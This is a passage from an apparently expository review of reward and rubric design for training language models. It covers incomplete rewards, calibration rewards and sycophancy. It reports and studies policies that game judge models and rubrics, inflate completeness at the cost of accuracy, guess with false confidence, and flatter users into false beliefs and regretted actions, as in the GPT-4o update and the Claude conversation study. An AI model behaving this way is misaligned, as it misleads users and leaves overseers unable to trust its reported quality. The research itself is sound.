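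People can also correct a rubric after a model has drafted it. *RUBAS* (2026) used 200 training examples to compare model-written rubrics for the safety of AI agents with a version that people had revised. The revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that the reviewers mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review model-written rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

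The order in which experts and the model write criteria probably matters. A long model-written draft could remind experts of criteria they had overlooked, as the master list did for Bond, Carlson and Keeney's students, but it could also narrow their attention to the criteria in the draft. Experts who write a few criteria before they see the draft can benefit from both their own ideas and its reminders. For safety, people should write the rules on when to refuse, because the models' own rubrics did worse than guessing on those decisions.

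## Deciding which qualities to keep: the cost of leaving one out

Raters, experts and language models can propose far more qualities than one reward can use. A judge model has to score every answer on every quality, and overlapping or vague qualities distort the total. So the designer has to cut the list, which requires some idea of how training will affect the qualities left out.

### A reward that covers only part of what matters

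*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. In the model, L qualities of an answer matter, and the answer's true value, U, rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same. The reward depends on only J of the qualities (J < L) and rises with each of those.

Each quality has a minimum level, and raising any quality uses more of a shared budget. Once the budget runs out, one quality can rise only if another falls. Training gradually changes the answers until the reward is as high as the budget allows.

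If this process settles on a final state, every quality outside the reward is at its floor, however important it is (Theorem 1). Suppose training has settled while an unrewarded quality is still above its floor. Lowering that quality a little would free some of the budget, and using it on a rewarded quality would raise the reward. The reward was therefore not at its maximum, so training can't have settled there.

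In an example adapted from the paper, an answer's true value is the sum of its scores for completeness, clarity, accuracy and candour about uncertainty. No score can fall below 0, and the squares of the four scores can total at most 100, so each extra point on a quality uses more of this budget than the last. The reward is completeness plus clarity. The squares total 63 at the start, and we assume that training uses up the remaining 37 before it lowers accuracy or candour.

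| Stage | Completeness | Clarity | Accuracy | Candour | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Spare budget used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More training | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Still more | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value peaks when the spare budget runs out and then falls, slowly at first, but a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. True value drops below its starting level only after the reward has passed 99.8% of its maximum, and gaining the last 0.14 points of reward means losing two points of accuracy and candour.

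The loss also depends on how many qualities the list leaves out. In this example, full optimisation gives a true value of 17.3 if the reward covers three of the four qualities, and 10 if it covers only one. If ten equally valuable qualities shared the budget and the reward covered nine, the final true value would be 95% of the best achievable. Leaving one quality off a long list therefore causes a modest loss, provided that a score of zero on that quality is tolerable.

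### How bad the loss can get

Theorem 2 deals with qualities that can fall much further. For any level of true value, however low, fully optimising the reward brings true value down to that level or below if an unnamed quality has a low enough floor. This holds whichever qualities the reward includes.

This holds under a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any chosen level of value, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Diminishing returns to every quality, plus some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition. It is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete reward that training can maximize while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

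Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem depends heavily on the floor. In one of his examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, the budget requires 2^happiness + 2^beauty to be at most 20, and the reward counts only happiness. With a floor of 0, optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. That total is worse than a starting point of 3 each, worth 6, but better than 2 each, worth 4. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would end only slightly higher, at 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7. So the theorem doesn't show that training on an incomplete reward always makes answers worse. A poor policy may improve overall even though training strips out every unlisted quality.

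Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, even though the same kind of harm can occur with such a measure. An overall quality rating from 1 to 5 has a lower limit, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it, though Theorem 1 still does.

The objection gives designers a reason to estimate the floor separately for each quality. An answer with no formatting is a nuisance, but a medical answer with no regard for safety could kill someone. Theorem 1 suggests also checking whether the best possible answer has every unnamed quality at its floor, because full optimisation can reach that answer only if it does. A reward for tax advice can probably leave out humour, since the best tax advice may contain none, but it can't leave out accuracy.

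### Keeping the qualities with the highest sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a rule for choosing the J qualities. They define the sensitivity of a quality as the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

Here, s is the current level of the quality and C is the total budget used. In the example, one more point of any quality adds 1 to true value and uses about 2s units of budget, so the sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.25 for completeness, 0.17 for clarity, and 0.10 for accuracy and candour.

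By Theorem 3, the designer should reward the qualities with the highest sensitivities, valuing them as the person does when the other qualities stay at their present levels. Any small enough change that raises this reward then also raises true value. Completeness and clarity were therefore the right pair to reward at the start. Rewarding accuracy and candour instead would have used up the spare budget and left true value at only 18.2. But once all four scores reach 5, all four sensitivities are 0.10 and no pair is safe to reward alone. Any further trade lowers true value, so the designer has to stop training or reward all four.

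The theorem assumes an efficient optimiser, one that lowers an unnamed quality only as much as it must to raise a rewarded one. Without that assumption, the worst case is bad for every incomplete list, since training could give up a lot of candour for a tiny gain in clarity. Real policies may well be inefficient. Removing the false claim from the padded paracetamol answer, for example, would not have lost it any points.

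A more serious weakness is that the rule ranks qualities only by how much they would add now, so it favours those the policy lacks and drops those it already does well. The rule left out accuracy and candour because they were the policy's strongest qualities at the start, but further training destroys them. Safety would also rank low and might be dropped, because a policy that seldom gives dangerous advice has little to gain from being slightly safer. In theory, a designer can avoid this by choosing the list again at short intervals, before the ranking changes. A designer who can choose only once needs to consider how much each quality could decline as well as how much it would add now.

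### A complete list with the wrong weights

A reward can include every quality people care about and still lead an AI system to sacrifice one of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that rise with each of these qualities but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheap ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. Depending on how the reward weighs the two, the system may maximise meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

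The theorem concerns states in which no quality can rise without another falling. If one of those states is bad, some reward that rises with every quality leads to it. In the four-quality example, the worst such state scores 10 on one quality and 0 on the rest, for a true value of 10.

A badly weighted sum can do more harm than leaving some qualities out. If the reward gives completeness ten times the weight of each other quality, full optimisation ends at a true value of 12.8, compared with 14.1 when it rewards only completeness and clarity, equally weighted. Milder errors do much less damage. With weights of 3 for completeness and clarity and 1 for accuracy and candour, the final value is 17.9. Even a small weight can protect a quality fairly well, provided the judge model can detect that quality. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful weightings exist but don't estimate how likely a designer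 is to choose one.

### When the result applies to language models

Nobody has measured the budget that a language model's answers share, so whether these theorems apply depends on the qualities and the training involved.

Some qualities compete for length. A warning takes up space that another fact could fill, and in a short answer the reader's attention is limited too. Clarity and accuracy often don't compete, since a correct sentence can be as short and plain as a wrong one. Candour takes few words, but it can compete with completeness more directly. If the rubric gives five points for stating the maximum dose, a policy without that information loses all five by saying so, and may win them by guessing. The theorem assumes that every quality uses some of the budget. If a quality uses none, training creates no pressure to remove it or to preserve it.

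The theorems also describe the end point of optimisation, which developers rarely reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes two common ways to limit optimisation: penalising the policy for moving away from the model it started from, and stopping early. The paper proves that limited optimisation of an imperfect reward can beat no optimisation, even when the reward carries little information about what people want, and calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof establishes that a suitable reward and amount of optimisation exist, but not how much optimisation suits a given reward. In the example, the best stopping point is a reward of 10, but it can't be identified from the reward alone. Finding that point in a real training run requires measuring the unlisted qualities.

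Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for a policy that the reward only partly controls. Let w be the true importance of a quality, r its weight in the reward, and λ the share of the policy's behaviour that follows the reward rather than the designer's real aims. They define a distortion index:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ) for a listed quality

D = 1 − λ for an unlisted one

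A low index means the policy puts too little effort into that quality relative to the others. The four-quality example fits their model exactly if each score is the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 100. With λ at 0.5, training ends with completeness and clarity at 6.3 each and the unlisted qualities, accuracy and candour, at 3.2 each, for a true value of 19.0. With λ at 0.9, accuracy and candour end at 0.7 each and the true value is 15.5. Under these assumptions, leaving a quality out still does harm, but its score doesn't fall to zero.

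In both models, the result depends on whether the reward responds to a quality, not on whether the list names it. If a single overall score exactly equalled the true value, raising it would improve the answers. Wang and Huang argue that such a score covers only one dimension of quality, however complex the reward model behind it, but this doesn't follow from its being one number. A holistic reward model may respond to many qualities nobody listed, while the score on a rubric item may barely change with the quality it is supposed to measure.

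An unlisted quality may also improve when a listed one does. For example, a policy that reasons more carefully in order to be complete may also become more accurate. Wang and Huang call this free-riding. They expect it to reduce the loss but not eliminate it, unless improvements in the listed qualities carry over fully to every unlisted one.

Correlations in existing data are weak evidence that an omitted quality will free-ride on the measured ones. Suppose a dataset contains answers from a weaker model that scores 4 on all four qualities and a stronger one that scores 5 on all four. The qualities correlate perfectly because the stronger model has a bigger budget, but each model still has to give up some of another quality to make its answers more complete. HelpSteer2's answers came from several models, which could partly explain its near-perfect correlation between correctness and helpfulness.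 Comparing several answers by the same policy to the same prompt is a better test.

For AI agents that use tools, the number of qualities to check may grow quickly as tools are added. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools introduces a quality of its own, such as whether the agent correctly passes the output of one tool to the other. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a list that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the qualities. Their assumption probably overstates the problem, because one general criterion about using outputs correctly could cover many pairs.

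### What economists found about partial rewards

Employers dealt with incomplete measures long before reward models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

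The answer depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises the standard distinction: tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. For a teacher with one measurable task and one unmeasurable task, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus rate for the measurable one is proportional to

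B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measurable task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasurable one. The fraction depends on how hard the teacher finds different mixes of the two tasks, and equals the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour on test skills displaces half an hour of creative teaching. If an hour of each is equally valuable, the bonus should be half what it would be without the displacement. If creative teaching is worth twice as much, there should be no bonus. When the tasks are complements, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger, because it encourages work on both.

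Home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in the extreme case where the job is worthless without care and attention to detail, and nobody can measure those. The proof assumes that builders will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide their effort among tasks as the customer asks.

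Earlier training has usually given a policy some of every quality, so the equivalent of paying it a fixed wage is to leave a measurable quality out of the reward and accept its present level. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, because cooperation with other drivers is much harder to reward. Similarly, a designer who can't score candour could protect it by reducing the weight on completeness.

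### Gaps that people fill and training doesn't

Contracts, like rubrics, are nearly always incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons that apply equally to both, and the right response depends on the reason. Perhaps nobody foresaw the problem, as with the false claim about swelling, and a second expert could help. Writing out every requirement may take too much work, so the designer has to set priorities. A court may be unable to verify that someone kept a promise, just as a judge model may be unable to check whether an answer's confidence is justified, so listing an item that nobody can check does little good. The parties may also leave a matter open because they expect to know more later, which is sensible only if they return to it.

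People cope with these gaps because law and custom fill in what a contract leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, someone paid to carry boxes across a room finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because of an implied duty not to break things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes loses no reward by breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any reliable solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

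They wrote this before chatbots were widely used. A current language model has learned a lot about customs from its training text and would usually predict that the vase should stay intact. But training on a reward that ignores vases does nothing to maintain the model's habit of leaving them intact, and weakens it if breaking them saves time. Norms left off the list can still affect the reward if a judge model rates the answer as a whole, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, and detects the fault.

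### Cutting a candidate list

These results support a procedure for shortening a list, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Write down every candidate quality, including those that no judge model can score, and merge any that describe the same thing.
2. For each type of prompt, drop the qualities that the best possible answer could do without entirely.
3. Estimate how bad an answer could be with each remaining quality at its floor. Keep those whose absence could cause serious harm, even if more of them would add little now. A required minimum protects them better than a weight, which strengths elsewhere can offset.
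4. Rank the others by sensitivity. An editor can improve a sample of the policy's current answers on one quality at a time, with the same small allowance for each, such as 40 extra words. The people who would use the answers then judge how much each edit helped. Keep the qualities with the largest gains.
5. For each quality near the cut-off, compare several answers by the same policy to the same prompt. If the quality tends to fall as the listed ones rise, keep it with at least a small weight. If it rises with them, dropping it is less risky.
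6. Measure how strongly the draft reward responds to each quality and compare this with its importance. Wang and Huang recommend calculating the response from the reward model's gradients or, where those aren't available, making small edits to answers and recording how the score changes. Their index can reveal a listed quality with too much or too little weight. It can't show which omission to fix first, because all unlisted qualities have the same value, 1 − λ.
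7. Where an important quality has no usable score, reduce the weight of the listed qualities that displace it, or train for less time.
8. Record each quality that was cut and its current level. A low rank reflects how good the policy is today, and the quality may need to return to the list if that level falls.

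## Two qualities that lists often miss: honesty about uncertainty and subtle harm

Designers often leave two important qualities off the list because nobody proposes them. One is honesty about uncertainty. The other is avoiding harm that is subtle because it builds up slowly or falls on someone other than the user. An answer that lacks either quality often makes a better impression because it sounds more confident or more supportive of the user.

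### Why confident wording passes for accuracy

An answer is honest about uncertainty if the confidence it expresses matches its chance of being right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 60% confidence, for example, 60% of them are right. A single answer can't show this, since the model may have guessed right. Raters who compare two answers therefore have little reason to mention calibration, and they often dislike hedging.

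Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects raters' judgement. In their first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, including refusals and factual mistakes. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall rating more than any other error, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. A policy trained on such ratings would be penalised less for a wrong answer than for declining to answer.

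In the second experiment, the researchers added an instruction that the raters couldn't see, telling the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
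|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, but chance can't easily explain why the raters missed so many of the errors in the assertive answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. These figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

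These raters were asked to judge factual accuracy, and tone still distorted their judgements of it. Adding an accuracy attribute therefore doesn't protect honesty about uncertainty, and may even discourage it if the people or models scoring accuracy mistake confidence for correctness.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were correlated (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell which caused the other. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The models differed in other ways too, so the researchers called this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness.

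### Overconfidence after training

Later research supports that suspicion. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), reward models have given negative scores to statements with hedging phrases. Plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, so the preference data seems to be biased more against doubt than in favour of emphatic certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes how reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right, and how training on those scores makes the policy overconfident. Before this training, a language model's probabilities for the next word are generally well calibrated.

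*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to a lack of measurement. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by benchmark score favour those that guess. A reward for correctness alone also favours guessing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models and reports that training for correctness alone generally produced the most overconfidence.

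Reward models differ in how much they favour confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this by attaching a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checking whether the level a reward model prefers corresponds to the answer's correctness. In two reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the preferred level already corresponded to correctness fairly well. The researchers can remove a preference for high confidence from a reward model's internal representation, but they expect this to discard useful information if the model wasn't strongly biased. A designer should therefore test for the bias before correcting it.

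### Rubrics that penalise admitting doubt

A written rubric could correct raters' dislike of hedging, but it can also turn that dislike into a rule. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) includes rubrics that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi K2 model. One item rewards clear and relevant answers and, when the user expects a choice, "a single, well-defined answer". Another rewards an objective tone without flattery. Two stricter rules forbid the model from opening with a compliment and from explaining why its answer is good.

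The developers warn that these rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rules prohibit phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the developers say that rewarding decisive answers may discourage appropriate caution, though they don't measure this effect. It makes sense to discourage stock disclaimers because they waste the reader's time, but the rules don't distinguish empty disclaimers from warranted ones.

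Rubrics written by language models can penalise candour even without a rule against hedging. In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that judge models chose far more accurately with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. They describe a user who asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate or saying how often the interest compounds. One answer contained a request for the rate but no calculation, and the other gave a figure based on an assumed rate of 3%.

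The human-written rubric required an answer to notice the missing information, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for the details, so the answer that asked for the rate won. The model-written rubric checked only whether the arithmetic was right under whatever assumptions the answer had made. Under that rubric, the answer that invented a rate won because the other contained no number.

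The result depends heavily on the invented rate. If the 120,000 is a single deposit and the interest compounds yearly, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. But the human rubric is arguably too strict, because it would also penalise an answer that asked for the rate and gave a clearly labelled example.

In the other case, a user wanted Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and to "handle all the cases". The human annotators considered the request impossible or unrealistic. One answer used simple text patterns that could convert only some queries, but claimed to handle them all. The other explained that full coverage wasn't feasible and proposed a converter for a limited set of queries.

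The human rubric required an answer to admit the limit, say which queries it supported, and write code for those. The model-written rubric was written as if full coverage were possible, and it also required a particular software library and programming pattern that the user hadn't requested. The honest answer beat the misleading one under the human rubric, but under the model-written rubric it failed as incomplete and the misleading one passed.

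Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often the pattern occurs. Correcting the rubric also doesn't guarantee the right verdict. In another comparison for the SQL request, neither answer worked. A judge model with the human rubric chose the one that compiled, even though it had only comments where the conversion code should have been.

### A reward for accurate confidence

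For questions with a known answer, a designer can reward honesty about uncertainty directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

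| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If a policy is right 60% of the time, a reward for correctness alone averages 0.60 whatever confidence the policy states. Under RLCR, stating 0.6 earns the highest average reward. Compared with stating 0.6, claiming certainty raises the reward by 0.16 when the answer is right but lowers it by 0.64 when it is wrong. A single lucky guess can still get full marks, as it can under UltraFeedback's honesty item, but over many questions the losses outweigh the gains.

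For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability is always best. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

The reward needs the correctness term as well as the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a policy could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, whereas an answer with a probability p > 0 of being right earns p² on average if the policy states its confidence as p.

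The logarithmic score, another standard way to judge forecasts, would not work in place of the Brier score because its penalty has no limit. If the reward were correctness minus this penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average about −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would again earn a higher reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. "Other tasks" are six question sets that the training didn't include.

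| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was trained for correctness alone, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 37%, which matched its share of wrong answers. A model that reported complete certainty in every answer would have the same error. RLCR almost eliminated the error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In an experiment on maths problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

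The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Just prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. But RLCR's error on other tasks was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Two 2026 papers develop this approach further. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* finds that a model that nearly always states similar confidence levels at the start of training rarely tries others, so the reward has little chance to reinforce better ones. The researchers therefore first train the model to state a wider and more accurate range of confidence, using targets derived from its own sampled answers. They report better calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* also builds on RLCR's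 reward and aims to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy.

RLCR needs an answer key and scores one confidence figure per answer. The padded paracetamol answer makes several claims, so each would have to be marked right or wrong and given its own confidence figure. An answer could also state 60% confidence at the end and still present its claims as settled fact. Without an answer key, designers have to rely on written criteria such as HealthBench's, which distinguish justified doubt from needless hedging.

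### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Many developers list safety, but often use the word to mean refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in early 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at the company mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It also describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A model can do all of these things even when the user isn't malicious and the topic isn't forbidden.

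OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

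An added signal can have this effect even if the original ones remain. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the primary signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI didn't publish its weights or an experiment that isolated the new signal.

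The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company had already discussed the risk. Its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, also explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the user data and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised that the behaviour was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

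A written policy against sycophancy had therefore not been enough to protect users. OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement.

### Harm over time and to other people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for subtle harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They focused on conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. After an initial screening, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

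The most common severe risk was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The risk of false beliefs usually grew during a conversation, as users built on each confirmation. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and workplace incidents as proof of a conspiracy against the user, often over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In another, it labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users decided to end relationships based on its verdicts. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told it they should have trusted their own intuition.

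These ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with users' values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale.

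Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. On a set of synthetic prompts, a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. A general attribute such as "harmless" therefore doesn't reliably cover this kind of harm.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) adds experimental evidence of harm to third parties. Participants who used a sycophantic model became less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Its answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than a non-sycophantic model's did, which may partly explain this. Participants still rated the sycophantic model's answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

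### Why subtle harm has no comparable formula

RLCR works because the researchers know the right answer when they compute the reward, but they have no such answer for subtle harm. A user may send a message and regret it only after the conversation ends, and the person hurt by the message never rates the model's answer.

The same text can also be harmful in one case and harmless in another. "You don't owe him a reply" may be good advice to someone leaving an abusive partner and bad advice to someone sulking after a minor argument. If both users describe their situations in the same words, a reward computed only from the prompt and answer must give both answers the same score, even with a better judge model. At best, the score could reflect the average harm from such advice. Training the reward model to estimate that average would require data on what later happened to the people involved,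 which ordinary preference pairs don't contain.

Scoring one answer at a time can also miss harm that accumulates. A single reassuring reply to a suspicious user may do little damage, but fifty in a row could help establish a delusion. Sharma and colleagues also define harm partly by the user's own values, which a conversation seldom reveals. Asking for a draft of a break-up message may be a sensible way to save effort or a decision the user will regret. A criterion against drafting such messages would prevent useful help as well as harm.

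Designers can still write criteria for the visible signs of subtle harm. Bai and colleagues' rule against opening compliments covers obvious flattery, but not agreement with a false belief. When a user describes a dispute, other criteria could require the answer to consider the other person's perspective, or forbid it from diagnosing someone based on one side's account. A judge model could also apply Sharma and colleagues' four-level scale to whole conversations. But a policy could learn to add a sentence about the other person's feelings and still encourage the user to act badly.

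Asking users for their opinions later would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could detect harm that users come to regret. But in Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so they might well have reported being satisfied.

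## Testing whether training is lowering an unlisted quality

The reward can't show a fall in a quality it doesn't measure, so a developer has to check the answers another way. Mahmoud and colleagues show how to do this for rubrics, and in their experiments the fall was large even with a good judge model.

### Separating a poor judge from an incomplete rubric

A policy's reward can rise without its answers improving, either because the judge model misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time.

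In the first test, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grades the same answers as the training judge, using the same rubric. If the training judge's scores rise much more than the panel's, the policy is exploiting the training judge's mistakes. In the second, the panel compares the trained policy's answers with those of the same model before rubric training, once with the rubric and once without. If the trained policy wins only with the rubric, the problem is probably something the rubric leaves out.

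The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. With the weak judge, the whole panel rejected 39% of these (by weight) early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong judge therefore left the policy far fewer mistakes to exploit, but still some.

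### The result with and without the rubric

For the second comparison, the researchers used the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The panel's choices with the rubric also barely predicted its choices without it. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel chose the untrained model on 82% of the prompts where it favoured the trained policy with the rubric, and on 86% of those where it favoured the untrained model with the rubric.

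Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts. The science run with the strong judge came closest to matching the untrained model. Its overall rating fell by 0.31, compared with 1.65 for the science run with the weak judge, but its answers won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

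### Why the rubric missed the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of criteria used. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Almost half of the weight was for including specific statements, such as the fact that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Criteria that require the judge to verify something or check that a fault is absent carried 8.6%, and 1.1% fitted neither group. This imbalance is consistent with the researchers' view that it is easier to list what an answer should include than the faults it might have.

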